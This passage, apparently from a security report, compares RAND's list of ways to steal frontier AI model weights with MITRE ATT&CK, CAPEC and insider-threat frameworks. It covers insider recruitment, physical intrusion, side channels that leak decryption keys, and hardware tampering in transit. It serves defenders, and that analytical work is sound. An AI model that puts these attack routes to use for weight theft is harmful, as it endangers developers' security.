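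Conversely, one exploit can have several ATT&CK labels. An intruder who attacks a service on another machine may gain that service's permissions, and MITRE notes under *Exploitation of Remote Services* that this can also count as *Exploitation for Privilege Escalation*.

MITRE's division suits people who monitor networks. For public-facing applications, MITRE advises them to look for unusual requests, followed by a burst of errors, a server process that opens a command shell, and perhaps a connection to an outside address. These traces probably look much the same whether or not a patch exists.

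Patch status matters more for prevention. Two of the eight mitigations MITRE lists for this technique, updating software and scanning for vulnerabilities, mainly help against reported flaws. The other six, including sandboxing and network segmentation, can also limit an attack through an unknown flaw. A company that relies on fast patching has therefore dealt with RAND's easiest vector but left the harder ones open, although all of them may map to the same technique.

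Zero-days at scale match ATT&CK least closely of the four vectors. ATT&CK has a sub-technique for acquiring vulnerabilities before an attack, but it covers both someone who buys one flaw and a government with a large stockpile. MITRE says preventive controls can't easily stop this activity because it happens outside the victim's systems. Each exploit used by an attacker with bulk access would still fall under the ordinary exploitation techniques.

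The lists also classify at least one real campaign differently. In ShadowRay, intruders exploited a flaw in exposed servers running Ray, a framework for distributing AI workloads, and stole computing power. MITRE lists the campaign under Exploit Public-Facing Application, whereas RAND uses it as an example of deliberate compromise of the ML supply chain. MITRE describes no tampering with a supplier, so RAND's neighbouring vector, existing flaws in the ML stack, would fit better and match MITRE's choice.

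### Expanding illegitimate access

RAND uses a single vector for an intruder who turns limited access into better credentials. One of its examples is the attack on the Sands casino company, in which the intruders breached a poorly protected test server, extracted a senior systems engineer's credentials from it, and used them to compromise the rest of the network.

An analyst using ATT&CK would need at least three techniques to describe what happened after the first breach. Extracting the credentials is classified as OS Credential Dumping, under the Credential Access tactic. Signing in with them counts as Valid Accounts, which appears under several tactics, including Privilege Escalation. Connecting to further machines counts as Remote Services, under Lateral Movement.

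RAND's other examples involve more MITRE techniques. In the LastPass breach, the intruder recorded an employee's keystrokes, which MITRE calls Input Capture. Intruders got into the retailer Target through a heating and ventilation contractor, which MITRE calls Trusted Relationship. RAND also cites the Target breach under supply chain attacks.

RAND's vector overlaps with only part of each of three MITRE tactics, and other RAND vectors cover some of the rest. In the matrix as it stood before version 19, these tactics were Privilege Escalation (14 techniques), Credential Access (17) and Lateral Movement (9). ATT&CK puts password guessing under Credential Access, but RAND gives it a separate vector. RAND treats software flaws that raise an intruder's privileges mainly as code vulnerabilities in the access control system. MITRE includes intruders who install their own remote access tools under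 Lateral Movement, which RAND would more naturally call running unauthorised code.

A single entry is reasonable for RAND's purpose. An intruder with a foothold often has several ways to get better credentials, so blocking one may only redirect the attack. But a team writing detection rules has to split the vector into separate techniques, because reading passwords from a machine's memory leaves different traces from signing in to another machine.

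RAND describes one weakness that would not show under ATT&CK's labels. Some interviewees described "break glass" access, emergency or administrative rights that let certain people reach sensitive information, including all the relevant encryption keys. These people may work in a legal department and know little about security. If an intruder took over one of their accounts, the ATT&CK label would be Valid Accounts, the same as for any other employee's account. For a company protecting weights, these few accounts deserve much more attention than the rest.

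### Backdoored algorithms and stolen keys

ATT&CK covers some ways of undermining access control, but the entries are scattered, and most describe the result of the attack rather than how the attacker made it possible.

Weak encryption, for example, maps only partly onto ATT&CK. The SolarWinds intruders forged Microsoft cloud authentication tokens, which fits the Forge Web Credentials technique well. RAND also cites a 2008 demonstration in which academics exploited a weakness in MD5, a method of computing digital fingerprints of data, to create a false certificate authority. Such an authority can make fake websites appear genuine. ATT&CK covers the use of false certificates but has no technique for breaking the underlying mathematics.

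Intentional backdoors are even harder to place in ATT&CK. An export version of TETRA, a radio standard that police forces use, had a backdoor that reduced the encryption key to 32 bits. The weakness dated from 1995 but became public only in 2023. ATT&CK's Weaken Encryption has a sub-technique for reducing key size, but it concerns an intruder who alters a network device. Supply Chain Compromise covers products that someone tampers with before delivery, whereas the TETRA equipment worked as its designers intended.

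Code vulnerabilities are the easiest of the four vectors to match. An intruder may use one to gain privileges or credentials, or may alter the sign-in software so that it records passwords. ATT&CK has a technique for each of these actions, but it doesn't group them by whether the flaw was in the access control system. That distinction matters to RAND because one such flaw can make the other access rules useless.

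Stolen secrets are difficult to map because the secret may not belong to the victim. In 2011, attackers breached DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and produced false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranian users. An analyst could describe the theft and the interception with separate ATT&CK techniques, but these apply to different organisations, so a company that checked only its own systems would miss the theft.

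RAND's list doesn't have a single place for stolen signing keys either. These keys let their holder mark software or sign-in tokens as genuine. RAND mentions them in its category for secret material that undermines a protocol, but it discusses thefts of Microsoft's code-signing keys under both expanding illegitimate access and supply chain attacks. A company checking its protection against stolen signing keys would have to look at three RAND categories and several ATT&CK techniques.

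### Bypassing the security system

All three bypass vectors, like the spare copy of the weights in the earlier example, are weaknesses that ATT&CK records only when someone exploits them. RAND's examples of faulty configuration include an access token with overly broad permissions, through which Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023.

The match is still partial because MITRE's technique for exploiting public-facing applications explicitly includes misconfigurations but doesn't cover an internal folder with loose permissions. Once the intruder is inside, the same ATT&CK techniques for collecting data apply to a main store of weights and a forgotten backup.

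RAND's vector for alternative access has a better counterpart in MITRE's External Remote Services. RAND cites hundreds of organisations, including Tesla, that left the administration consoles of Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines, open to the internet without a password. RAND's vector covers only neglected entrances like these, while External Remote Services also covers an intruder who uses the ordinary remote-access service with a stolen password.

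### Published crosswalks have the same problem

Mappings made by specialists also match entries of different breadth. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1190 Exploit Public-Facing Application* maps several entries in VERIS, a vocabulary Verizon developed for recording security incidents, to T1190, a single technique in MITRE's ATT&CK. Each of these entries covers a particular way of exploiting software, such as SOAP array abuse, which attacks a format for exchanging messages between programs.

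It labels these matches "related-to", which is accurate but doesn't show which entry is broader, so a reader can't use the label to convert counts from one system to the other. Two incidents with different VERIS labels may have the same ATT&CK label, and nobody can recover the difference from ATT&CK alone.

A crosswalk to security controls adds a complication because it matches attacks to defences. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1210 Exploitation of Remote Services Mappings* lists at least seven controls from NIST's catalog that protect against that one technique, including fixing flaws, monitoring systems and guarding the boundaries between networks. A company with five of the seven hasn't necessarily covered five sevenths of the technique, since the controls differ in strength and may stop the same attacks.

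CAPEC, MITRE's catalog of attack patterns against software, would probably raise the same difficulty as VERIS. It divides attacks on programs more finely than ATT&CK does, and many of its patterns could map to the technique Exploit Public-Facing Application. Some parts, such as password guessing, should be easier to match because ATT&CK also has detailed sub-techniques for them.

### What happens to a coverage figure

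The crosswalk gives different, arithmetically correct figures for how much of RAND's list ATT&CK covers, depending on how partial matches are counted. Coverage is 18 per cent if only close matches count, 79 per cent if partial matches count fully, and 49 per cent if each partial match gets half credit.

The share of ATT&CK techniques that appear in the tables is no better as a measure. The tables list 29 of the 227 techniques, or 13 per cent, but the row for expanding illegitimate access also includes "many others", which could stand for dozens more. A more detailed table would raise the percentage without any change to RAND's list.

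A company that converts an ATT&CK coverage map into a claim about protecting weights can overstate its protection. Exploit Public-Facing Application appears in seven rows of the crosswalk, across four RAND categories. If the company marks that technique as covered because it installs patches quickly, an automatic conversion could mark all seven vectors as at least partly covered, including zero-days and faulty configuration, which patching doesn't fix.

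Defenses may cover only part of a technique. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, in a page of the same title for Amazon's cloud services, gives some of Amazon's configuration checks an overall score of Partial against T1190, because each check applies to only some of the services that can host a public application and protects against only some forms of exploitation. A map that marks techniques only as covered or not covered omits the detail needed to assess coverage of RAND's narrower vectors.

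New releases of ATT&CK also change the percentages. A company whose defences covered 100 techniques would have had 46 per cent coverage in October 2025, when ATT&CK had 216 techniques, 45 per cent in April 2026, when it had 222, and 44 per cent under version 20, which has 227. Its coverage would have fallen although it was no less secure and might even have improved its existing defences.

Counts of techniques can also be misleading about attackers. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), a study for the AI company Anthropic, maps real AI-enabled attacks onto ATT&CK. It reports patterns that challenge the assumption that attackers who use a wider range of techniques are more dangerous. An attacker who needs only a few techniques to copy the weights may be a greater threat than one who tries dozens and fails.

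A crosswalk is more useful for finding specific gaps. For each partial match, a company can note what the ATT&CK entry leaves out and check that point directly. For Exploit Public-Facing Application, it would ask what still protects the weights if the flaw has no patch. For additional copies, it would search its storage for checkpoints outside the main store.

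## What do the catalogs add on spies, coercion and insiders?

An employee who already has permission to read the weights can get past many defences that stop an outsider. Five of RAND's 38 vectors are ways for an attacker to get help from such an employee, or from the whole organisation. None of the five has a close match in ATT&CK.

### RAND's five vectors

The category "bribes and cooperation" covers people who help willingly, whether for money, as a favour or out of conviction. RAND cites Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who said he had spied purely for money, and Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba from inside American intelligence for well over a decade. Cuba recruited Montes because she opposed US policy in Central America. The helper doesn't have to know anything is wrong, since an attacker can present a bribe as a fee for testing a new product.

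Extortion uses a threat to the employee or to their friends and family instead of a reward. States can threaten prison, but RAND points out that even a minor criminal can find out where somebody lives. An attacker can also talk an employee into a small breach of the rules and then threaten to report it. Such a case turns from cooperation into extortion, so anyone counting incidents would have to decide how to classify it.

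In candidate placement, the attacker employs and trains someone, then helps them get a sensitive job. This costs more than approaching existing staff, but the access is more reliable. Many organisations hire by similar criteria, so a state can train an agent long before it chooses a target.

RAND's examples of placement are uneven. Kim Philby, a British intelligence officer who worked for the Soviet Union, is a classic case. Hanjuan Jin, a Motorola engineer whom prosecutors accused of taking confidential documents for China, is a weaker example. In 2012 a federal judge convicted her of stealing trade secrets but acquitted her of economic espionage, so there is little reason to think a foreign state placed her.

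The other two vectors concern the organisation itself. With organisational leverage, an attacker gains financial or legal influence over a company, for example through an innocent-looking investment. The investor might then promote a partnership that gives another institution legitimate access, and the company may never realise what has happened. With organisationally approved access, some or all of the company's leaders knowingly agree to the access, perhaps for payment.

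RAND's only example of approved access is Carnivore, a tool the FBI used around 2000 to monitor internet traffic under court authorisation. This differs greatly from selling a model to a foreign buyer. The vector still deserves attention, because a company's security staff report to the people who would have approved the access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues left approved access out of their 2026 list of vectors for algorithmic insights, but kept the other four and added seduction, elicitation and former employees.

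RAND's category leaves out two kinds of insider. RAND puts careless staff under other vectors, such as exposed credentials and faulty configuration, although it says they account for a large part of insider risk. An employee who steals the weights on their own initiative has no vector, because all five vectors in the category involve an outside party who recruits, places or influences someone. RAND instead treats this employee as a type of attacker, in the same class as major criminal groups (OC3). Insiders have far less money and skill than those groups but much better access. RAND groups the two together because defending robustly against either takes a similar investment.

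### The recruiter's disguise

RAND argues that recruiting employees is easier and safer for the attacker than most people assume. People tend to imagine a foreign agent asking an employee to betray the company. Many employees would refuse out of loyalty, and any who reported the request would expose the foreign state.

But the recruiter doesn't have to reveal who they work for or what they want. A false identity reduces their risk if the employee reports them, and lets them choose a story that suits the employee's beliefs. They might pose as a campaigner for openness to an employee who thinks the company is too secretive, or describe a plan to slow AI down to one who thinks it is advancing too fast. In both cases the employee believes they are serving their own cause, so loyalty to the company offers less protection.

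The reasoning is sound but incomplete, and RAND gives no figures on how often such approaches succeed. A report can also hurt an attacker who used a false identity, because the company would still learn that somebody is approaching its staff and could warn them.

The disguise probably works better for some requests than for others. A researcher may see nothing odd in discussing a training method with a friendly academic. It is harder to invent an innocent reason for wanting a password or a copy of a model, although an employee who favours publishing the weights might accept one.

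Some recruiters are open about their purpose. LAPSUS$, a criminal group active since at least 2021, advertised that it wanted to buy credentials from employees and contractors of its targets. According to Microsoft, quoted in Krebs on Security (2022), the accomplice handed over a password and approved the sign-in prompt for a fee, or had remote-control software installed on a work computer. Microsoft found cases where this had worked, including some where the recruit worked for a supplier. In August 2023 a London jury found two teenagers responsible for attacks by the group.

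### What MITRE records about recruitment

LAPSUS$ is a good test of ATT&CK because MITRE knew that the group recruited insiders and had to classify the recruitment. The January 2024 revision of MITRE's *LAPSUS$* (2022) divides it between two techniques. Paying employees, suppliers and business partners for credentials comes under Compromise Accounts, in the sub-technique for email accounts. Recruits who approved a sign-in prompt or installed remote-control software come under User Execution, a technique that otherwise mostly covers users whom an attacker has tricked into running something.

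ATT&CK does describe recruitment, in the procedure-level text beside two of its labels. But neither label mentions it, and a coverage map usually keeps only the labels, so a company that looked up User Execution on its map would have no reason to think about bribery.

Nothing in the later steps reveals the recruitment. LAPSUS$ also bought credentials from criminal forums and phoned help desks to have passwords reset. MITRE labels these methods separately, but the sign-in that follows is Valid Accounts however the group got the password. Where the group went through outside identity providers such as Okta, MITRE's label is Trusted Relationship. A defender who sees only the sign-in can't tell whether the employee was careless, deceived or paid. The difference matters afterwards because new training may help a deceived employee but won't stop a paid one.

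The Social Engineering technique that MITRE added in version 19 comes closer to RAND's category. MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026) mentions recruiting processes as a way to make a request look routine, and threats of repercussions as a way to make a user act quickly, so some extortion would fit. It doesn't cover paying an employee or placing one.

The recommended defences are also designed for users who mean well. MITRE lists extra checks on password resets and approvals, auditing, and user training. Its detection rules mostly look for a sensitive action soon after a message, an invitation or a help desk request. This is a sensible way to catch an employee who has been deceived, but a recruit who met the recruiter at a conference knows what they are doing, and there is no message for the rules to match.

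Extra checks are probably the most useful of these against a willing accomplice, if a second person does them. The sign-in prompts that LAPSUS$ faced didn't help, because the accomplice approved them.

### MITRE's knowledge base on insiders

MITRE addresses the gap with a separate catalog, the Insider Threat TTP Knowledge Base (TTP stands for tactics, techniques and procedures). Its Center for Threat-Informed Defense started it because people running insider-threat programmes had no common language for sharing what they had seen without naming anyone. In *A Threat-Informed Community is Necessary for Defense to Function*, Sundar (2026) describes it as the first open, evidence-based knowledge base of insiders' techniques with contributions from several sectors. Sundar directs research at the center, so the claim to be first is MITRE's own.

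The center later added more techniques, ways to detect and prevent them, and Observable Human Indicators, which are attributes of the insider that give context to the technical record. This goes beyond ATT&CK, whose techniques describe only what an intruder does. But the knowledge base still starts from the insider's behaviour inside the company, so a recruiter who never touches the company's systems would appear in it only indirectly, if at all.

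The main difficulty is that insiders mostly do ordinary things. Sundar gives the examples of zipping files and running ipconfig, a standard command that displays a computer's network settings. In 2026 the center plans to apply its earlier research on "ambiguous techniques", meaning behaviour that looks the same whether the person's intent is honest or hostile. The team grouped these techniques by what an attacker would use them for, identified the logs a defender needs to tell honest use from hostile use, and scored how reliable each log is for that purpose. The center also plans to set out what technology, policies and governance a company needs before it can use the knowledge base.

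This plan suits weight theft well. An engineer who trains models may read checkpoints every day, so a log entry for reading one is almost no evidence of intent. The engineer's assigned project, the destination of the copy and the steps before and after would be better evidence. MITRE only announced the project in February, so it is not yet known whether the method can separate theft from ordinary work without too many false alarms.

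### The Insider Threat Matrix

The Insider Threat Matrix, an independent framework from the security company Forscie, starts earlier, with the person's motive. Its other four columns are means, preparation, infringement and anti-forensics. Means are whatever put the person in a position to do harm, such as their access, and infringement is the harmful act itself. The motives include personal gain, resentment and coercion, as well as carelessness and honest mistakes, so the matrix also covers the staff whom RAND moved out of its human intelligence category.

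Including motive helps a company distinguish cases that need different responses. Two engineers who copy the same file to the same place would look identical in ATT&CK, even if one is selling it and the other is protecting a threatened relative. But logs don't show motive. An investigator may establish it after interviews or a trial, and sometimes not even then. The motive column is therefore more useful for investigating a case and planning support for staff than for raising an alarm.

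Listing coercion as a motive also doesn't replace RAND's vectors, because it describes only the employee's side of extortion. A company deciding how much protection it needs also has to know about the attacker, and RAND describes who would be capable of attempting the extortion.

### Linwei Ding and the North Korean workers

The best-known insider case at an AI company is that of Linwei Ding, a Google software engineer. American prosecutors charged him in March 2024 with stealing trade secrets about the chips and software in Google's AI supercomputers, and added economic espionage charges in February 2025. They said he had copied files to a personal cloud account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft.

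The charges against Ding concerned documents about infrastructure, not model weights, so the case falls outside the scope of RAND's catalog. The method would still matter to a company guarding weights, but it is hard to place among RAND's vectors. Prosecutors dated the first copying to May 2022, some weeks before a Chinese start-up offered Ding a senior post. On that timing, the offer doesn't explain why he began, and RAND's "bribes and cooperation" vector fits only his later conduct. Economic espionage requires an intention to benefit a foreign government, or knowledge that the theft will do so, but not recruitment by that government.

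The North Korean cases are closer to candidate placement. Workers use stolen or invented identities to get remote technology jobs, often with help from people in the employer's country. In July 2024 KnowBe4, an American security training company, disclosed that it had hired such a worker, who began loading malware as soon as the company laptop arrived. KnowBe4 said it had blocked the attempt before losing any data. In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman of Arizona to eight and a half years in prison for hosting laptops that made overseas workers appear to be in the United States. Prosecutors said the scheme had involved more than 300 American companies and brought in over $17 million.

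RAND describes placing an insider as an expensive method for capable states. Judging by the North Korean scheme, remote hiring has made a crude version much cheaper, since the workers' wages cover its cost. Most of these workers seem to be after the salary, but the FBI warned in January 2025 that some had copied their employers' code and demanded money for it. A state can therefore use workers it placed for income to steal or extort, without placing anyone new.

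ATT&CK has more on the reverse scheme, in which a fake employer targets job seekers. The Impersonation page of MITRE's *Social Engineering* (2026) lists several North Korean operations in which the attackers pose as recruiters and trick applicants into running malware. The nearest entry for a false applicant is the technique for generating forged documents, which covers the preparation but not the months of apparently normal work that follow.

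The table compares how the four schemes would classify the three cases. The ATT&CK labels for LAPSUS$ are MITRE's own, and the other entries are inferences from each scheme's definitions.

| Scheme | LAPSUS$ recruits | Linwei Ding | North Korean workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | Bribes and cooperation | No exact vector; an insider in class OC3 | Candidate placement |
| ATT&CK | Compromise Accounts and User Execution, then Valid Accounts | Collection and Exfiltration | Forged documents, then whatever the worker does on the network |
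| MITRE's insider knowledge base | The recruit's actions at work | The sequence of copying and uploading | Actions after hiring, with human indicators |
| Insider Threat Matrix | Motive of personal gain, plus the access sold | Probable motive, preparation and the copying itself | Motive, and employment as the means |

Ding's entry omits Valid Accounts because he used his own account and the access Google had given him. An analyst could apply the label more broadly to include him, but it would then cover every employee who misuses a login. That may be the clearest reason to keep a separate catalog of insiders.

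### The expert ratings of 2026

The 20 participants in Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' study rated human intelligence threats as highly feasible for every class of attacker, from OC1 to OC5, and most consistently named them as the highest priority. The experts in RAND's 2024 study of weights gave very varied answers about the feasibility of these attacks, though they generally agreed that insiders were a serious risk. The two groups were judging attacks on different assets, so the difference doesn't show that experts have become more worried about weights.

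The ratings need some care because only three of the 20 participants had expertise in human intelligence attacks. According to the methods chapter, participants judged yes or no whether each vector was feasible, and the researchers combined the answers and converted them to a five-point scale. If so, a high score shows that most participants thought an attack was feasible, not how likely it is to succeed.

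The finding also can't apply equally to all seven human vectors. An amateur (OC1) doesn't have the time or money to train an agent and get them hired. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give examples of attacks that even an amateur could manage, and only one of them, risks from former employees, comes from the human intelligence category. The others include social engineering, exposed credentials and misconfigured systems. These all rely on a mistake or weak process on the defender's side, so the attacker needs little skill.

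Much of the experts' concern was about employees who give away sensitive information in casual conversations, conference presentations or social settings, without anyone bribing or threatening them. Technical controls can do little to prevent these disclosures.

### Why weights are different

Elicitation and former employees, two of the human vectors that the 2026 study added, are much weaker routes to weights than to algorithmic insights. An insight may be short enough to explain in a half-hour call, which at an ordinary speaking pace is about 4,500 words, or roughly 27 kilobytes of text. One terabyte of weights is about 37 million times as much. Nobody can memorise a frontier model's weights or reveal them in conversation, and a former employee who took no files can't give them to a new employer.

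MITRE's matrices and the kill chains are still relevant when an insider helps the attacker. A talkative engineer may reveal where the company keeps its checkpoints or who has permission to read them, and RAND would count that as a successful attack if it directly helped someone steal the weights. But the attacker would still have to get in and copy the file.

Bribery, extortion and placement apply better to weight theft, because they can provide access as well as information. The LAPSUS$ recruits didn't need to know anything secret beyond a password. An engineer with the right permissions who provided the same help could give an attacker access to a model of any size. Size doesn't rule out a physical copy either, since a portable drive can hold several terabytes.

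Fewer people can help steal weights than can leak research insights, though. Any researcher who knows an insight can pass it on, but most work with a model doesn't involve reading the full weights, so a company can restrict that access to very few people. From RAND's second security level upwards, the weights must also stay on servers and off laptops. A recruiter then has to find one of the people with access, or someone who can change the permissions.

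Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up knowledge as the main defence for insights, but this also works differently for weights. They expect that a planted employee in a well-compartmented company would reach only one area of research, though the employee would still be hard to detect. A model's weights are harder to divide, because anyone who can copy the whole file gets the whole model. For weights, it matters more that no one can make such a copy alone.

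As far as anyone has shown, neither of the two leaks of model weights that RAND counts involved a spy or a hacker. Meta had given its 2023 model to approved researchers, and a copy soon appeared on a public forum. Mistral's chief executive blamed the 2024 leak on an overenthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. Both leaks began outside the company, after the developer had shared the files, so monitoring only the developer's own staff would have missed them.

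## What do they add on physical access and tampered hardware?

An attacker who can't recruit anyone with access to the weights can try to reach the machines instead. Only one of RAND's seven vectors for doing so, planted portable devices, has a close match in ATT&CK. But ATT&CK isn't representative of general security lists on this subject, since CAPEC, MITRE's catalog of attack patterns, has had entries on theft and tampered components since 2014.

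### From a planted cable to an army

RAND argues that an intruder with physical access to a system can usually get its data eventually, even if the data is encrypted. The intruder can leave behind a device or program that records a password or waits for a legitimate user to unlock the system. Such devices are cheap; RAND cites an $80 USB drive that types commands into a computer and a $180 USB cable with a remote-control chip inside.

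Attackers run a higher risk of arrest in a building than on a network, but RAND says a capable organisation can anonymously hire local criminals if the site is easy to enter. RAND also cites a database of more than 20,000 American data breaches, almost 12 per cent of which had some physical element. This is weak evidence about data centres because, as RAND acknowledges, the database may define a physical element differently.

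The table gives one of RAND's examples for each vector. The last column is an inference about what someone who wants model weights would gain from a similar attack.

| RAND vector | Example | Possible gain for a weight thief |
|---|---|---|
| Direct access to sensitive systems | Attackers posing as night cleaners put keystroke recorders on computers at a Japanese bank in London | Passwords, or a foothold on a server |
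| Planted portable devices | A USB device from a car park infected US Defense Department systems in 2008 | A foothold inside the network |
| Access to devices elsewhere | US border officers pressured a NASA employee into letting them search his work phone | Credentials and messages |
| Evading physical access controls | Activists got into the live feeds of well over 100,000 security cameras | A way to enter unseen |
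| Penetrating hardware protection | Researchers froze memory chips to recover encryption keys | The key to an encrypted copy |
| Armed break-in | Robbers overpowered a guard at a Chicago data centre and took servers | Disks, probably encrypted |
| Military takeover | Soldiers entered data centres across Myanmar on the day of the 2021 coup | The whole cluster, perhaps still running |

The examples of force are the weakest evidence for weight theft. The Chicago robbery looks like ordinary crime. It was the fourth break-in at the site in two years, and the robbers took equipment worth thousands of dollars. Myanmar's army was acting in its own country. RAND thinks a foreign state could seize a data centre without much difficulty but would face very severe consequences, probably including retaliation.

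An open attack also warns the owner, who might destroy the decryption keys in time to leave the attacker with unreadable disks. But machines that are running a model need the weights in usable form, so this works only if somebody can cut the power or wipe the memory first. A planted device gives no such warning, so in this respect the cheaper attacks on RAND's scale are more worrying than the expensive ones.

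### Why a slow leak matters

Side channels, such as a machine's power use, sound or timing, usually carry very little data, so many people consider it infeasible to steal terabytes of weights through them. RAND doesn't dispute that, but it is concerned that an attacker can leak the key that decrypts the weights through a side channel.

If a channel leaked one bit per second, an attacker would need about 250,000 years to collect one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. RAND recommends encryption with a strength of at least 256 bits from its second security level upwards, and a 256-bit key would leak in a little over four minutes. In a real attack, the attacker may have to measure the same operation many times to be sure of each bit. But the terabyte file is about 31 billion times as large as the key, so even a very poor channel could leak the key soon enough to be useful.

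The key is useless without the encrypted file, which the attacker still has to copy by some other route. Copying that file could be easier than copying the unencrypted weights if the company guards its encrypted backups less closely. The attacker could also use the side channel to steal a login credential and then request the weights as an authorised user.

RAND cites researchers who extracted decryption keys from outside a room with $3,000 of equipment. Others have shown that information can leak between graphics processors in the same machine, or between applications that share a processor. RAND expects AI accelerators to be more vulnerable than older kinds of chip because they are relatively new. But none of its examples involves the weights of a frontier model, and its experts disagreed strongly about how feasible such attacks are.

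The vector also includes attacks that don't require close access. Some side channels need a microphone or an antenna near the target, but others need only a program running on the same shared hardware. Shielding a server room against radio leaks does not prevent attacks through shared hardware.

RAND treats eavesdropping and wiretaps as a separate vector, which covers continuous collection by hidden microphones, cameras and cable taps. A tap could complete the theft by itself if it captured the weights in transit, but an overheard conversation would yield at most a password or material for extortion. Ordinary encryption addresses much of the risk on outside networks. Links inside a cluster are harder to protect because accelerators constantly exchange data as they work. *Security Architecture Overview*, a chapter of the SL5 standard, calls for encryption on those links too.

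### What ATT&CK records about hardware

Four entries in ATT&CK deal with hardware most directly:

- Hardware Additions: the attacker connects a new device to a system or network.
- Replication Through Removable Media: malware travels on a USB drive or similar device.
- Exfiltration Over Physical Medium: the attacker carries data out on a drive.
- Compromise Hardware Supply Chain: the attacker alters a product before the customer receives it.

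MITRE's *Hardware Additions* separates the first two by what the device does. A drive that only delivers malware belongs under removable media, while a hardware addition gives the system a new function the attacker can abuse. RAND's $180 cable is therefore a hardware addition, although RAND discusses it with USB sticks.

Public references to real attackers using this technique are scarce, though many security testers use it, according to the version 16.1 text reproduced in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1200 Hardware Additions Mappings*. One documented case is DarkVishnya, a series of bank robberies in Eastern Europe that the security company Kaspersky described in 2018. The robbers entered the banks' offices and connected laptops and small computers to the internal networks.

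Removable media have a much longer record. RAND cites the security company ESET, which counted 17 malware frameworks that used USB devices to reach air-gapped networks over 15 years and suspected that states were behind all of them. Removable media also matter for the best-protected AI clusters, because the SL5 design strictly limits outgoing data from the enclosures that hold the weights and requires any larger transfer to go on encrypted physical media. The limit makes theft over the network harder, but it also means that people will carry drives full of weights between buildings. ATT&CK's entry for carrying data out on a drive would apply to a thief who took one, even if the theft happened in transit.

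The ATT&CK entries mostly describe the device or the data and barely cover how the attacker got into the room. MITRE once had a technique called *Unauthorized user introduces compromise delivery mechanism*, whose title mentioned an intruder, but it has retired that technique and now refers readers to Hardware Additions. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense also links two entries in Verizon's incident vocabulary, physical access and hardware tampering, to Hardware Additions, so the label may refer to a plugged-in cable or an altered circuit board.

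### CAPEC has many of the missing entries

The Common Attack Pattern Enumeration and Classification (CAPEC) sorts its patterns into six domains: software, hardware, communications, supply chain, social engineering and physical security. Within each domain, MITRE's *Domains of Attack* arranges the patterns by level of detail, from abstract "meta" patterns to detailed ones aimed at a particular technology.

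MITRE's physical security domain, *CAPEC-514*, covers techniques that exploit weaknesses in a system's physical security. MITRE describes one of its patterns, Bypassing Physical Security, as evading guards and surveillance and then getting through mechanical or electronic locks. This pattern is close to RAND's vector for evading physical access controls but broader, since RAND concentrates on hacking the digital parts of those controls.

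MITRE's own catalogs use the term "physical security" in two senses. In its entry on physical theft, MITRE (2014) notes that CAPEC uses the term for access to buildings and rooms. CWE, MITRE's companion list of software and hardware weaknesses, uses it for access to hardware components. A company could provide the first kind of security with guards and the second with tamper-resistant chips.

Comparing the three lists shows where the gap is. The CAPEC column gives the nearest pattern, which may be narrower or broader than the act.

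| Act | RAND | ATT&CK | CAPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting past locks and cameras | Evading physical access controls | Only the hacking of online systems | Bypassing Physical Security |
| Stealing a laptop or drive | Access to devices elsewhere | No technique for the theft | Physical Theft |
| Leaving an infected USB stick | Planted portable devices | Replication Through Removable Media | USB Memory Attacks |
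| Reading a machine's emissions | Side-channel attacks | None | Compromising Emanations Attack |
| Disturbing a chip until it gives up secrets | Penetrating hardware protection | None | Hardware Fault Injection |
| Altering equipment before delivery | Services and equipment | Compromise Hardware Supply Chain | Several supply-chain patterns |
| Seizing the building by force | Armed break-in; military takeover | None | None |

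The crosswalk with ATT&CK counts side channels and attacks on protected chips as unmatched, but CAPEC has a pattern for each. Those rows therefore show a gap in ATT&CK and can't support a claim that general security lists ignore hardware. ATT&CK grew out of the study of intruders on a corporate network, so it isn't surprising that it doesn't cover locks.

RAND still adds to CAPEC by covering violence and the places where employees take their devices, such as homes, hotels and borders. CAPEC rates the skill that many patterns require, but skill is only part of what RAND means by operational capacity, since an army can take over a building without much technical skill.

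A security team that already works with MITRE's lists could use CAPEC to fill in most of the hardware rows. It would then need RAND mainly for attacks that use force and for deciding how capable an attacker to defend against.

### Tampering between the factory and the data centre

Interdiction means intercepting equipment on its way to the buyer, altering it and sending it on. RAND lists no separate vector for it. A tampered server would fall under services and equipment, one of the supply chain vectors. A tampered accelerator would fit better under deliberate compromise of the ML supply chain, which explicitly includes graphics processors. If the alteration weakened a device's encryption, an analyst might choose the vector for intentional backdoors.

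The lack of a separate entry matters in practice because interdiction needs different defences from an untrustworthy manufacturer. Much of RAND's advice on hardware concerns who makes it. From SL3, a company should buy from providers it has reviewed, and at SL5 only from an extremely reliable source or its own factory. Choosing an honest manufacturer doesn't help if someone opens the crate at an airport. To guard against that, the company needs to know who has handled the shipment and inspect it on arrival. RAND recommends checking hardware at SL4, and the SL5 standard goes further, calling for physical inspection and tests for tampering and counterfeits.

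CAPEC is more precise about timing. According to *CAPEC-522*, a copy of its entry on malicious replacement of hardware components, the attacker needs physical access after the system leaves the manufacturer and before the victim installs it. The entry describes interdiction without using the term. The attacker also needs advanced knowledge of the system's design and the ability to make replacement parts, so the attack suits well-equipped organisations. Akaoma's *CAPEC-522 Malicious Hardware Component Replacement* quotes a broader pattern that covers tampering at any stage of distribution, during which a product may pass through several suppliers and integrators.

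These patterns go back to a catalog of supply chain attacks that MITRE compiled for the US Defense Department during fiscal 2013. It covers attacks in which someone inserts malicious components, and MITRE compiled it to help the department plan how to protect what it buys. The catalog predates the first public release of ATT&CK.

Hardware tampering can also get an attacker into a building. In one CAPEC example (MITRE, 2014), an attacker who has substituted a component can use their own card to pass a physical security checkpoint. RAND would need both a supply chain vector and a physical vector to describe this attack.

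ATT&CK includes interdiction but doesn't separate it from tampering in the factory. Its definition of the relevant sub-technique, reproduced in Positive Technologies' *T1195.003*, covers any manipulation of hardware before the final consumer receives it. CAPEC's entries for component substitution and malicious replacement both point to this sub-technique.

### Documented and disputed cases

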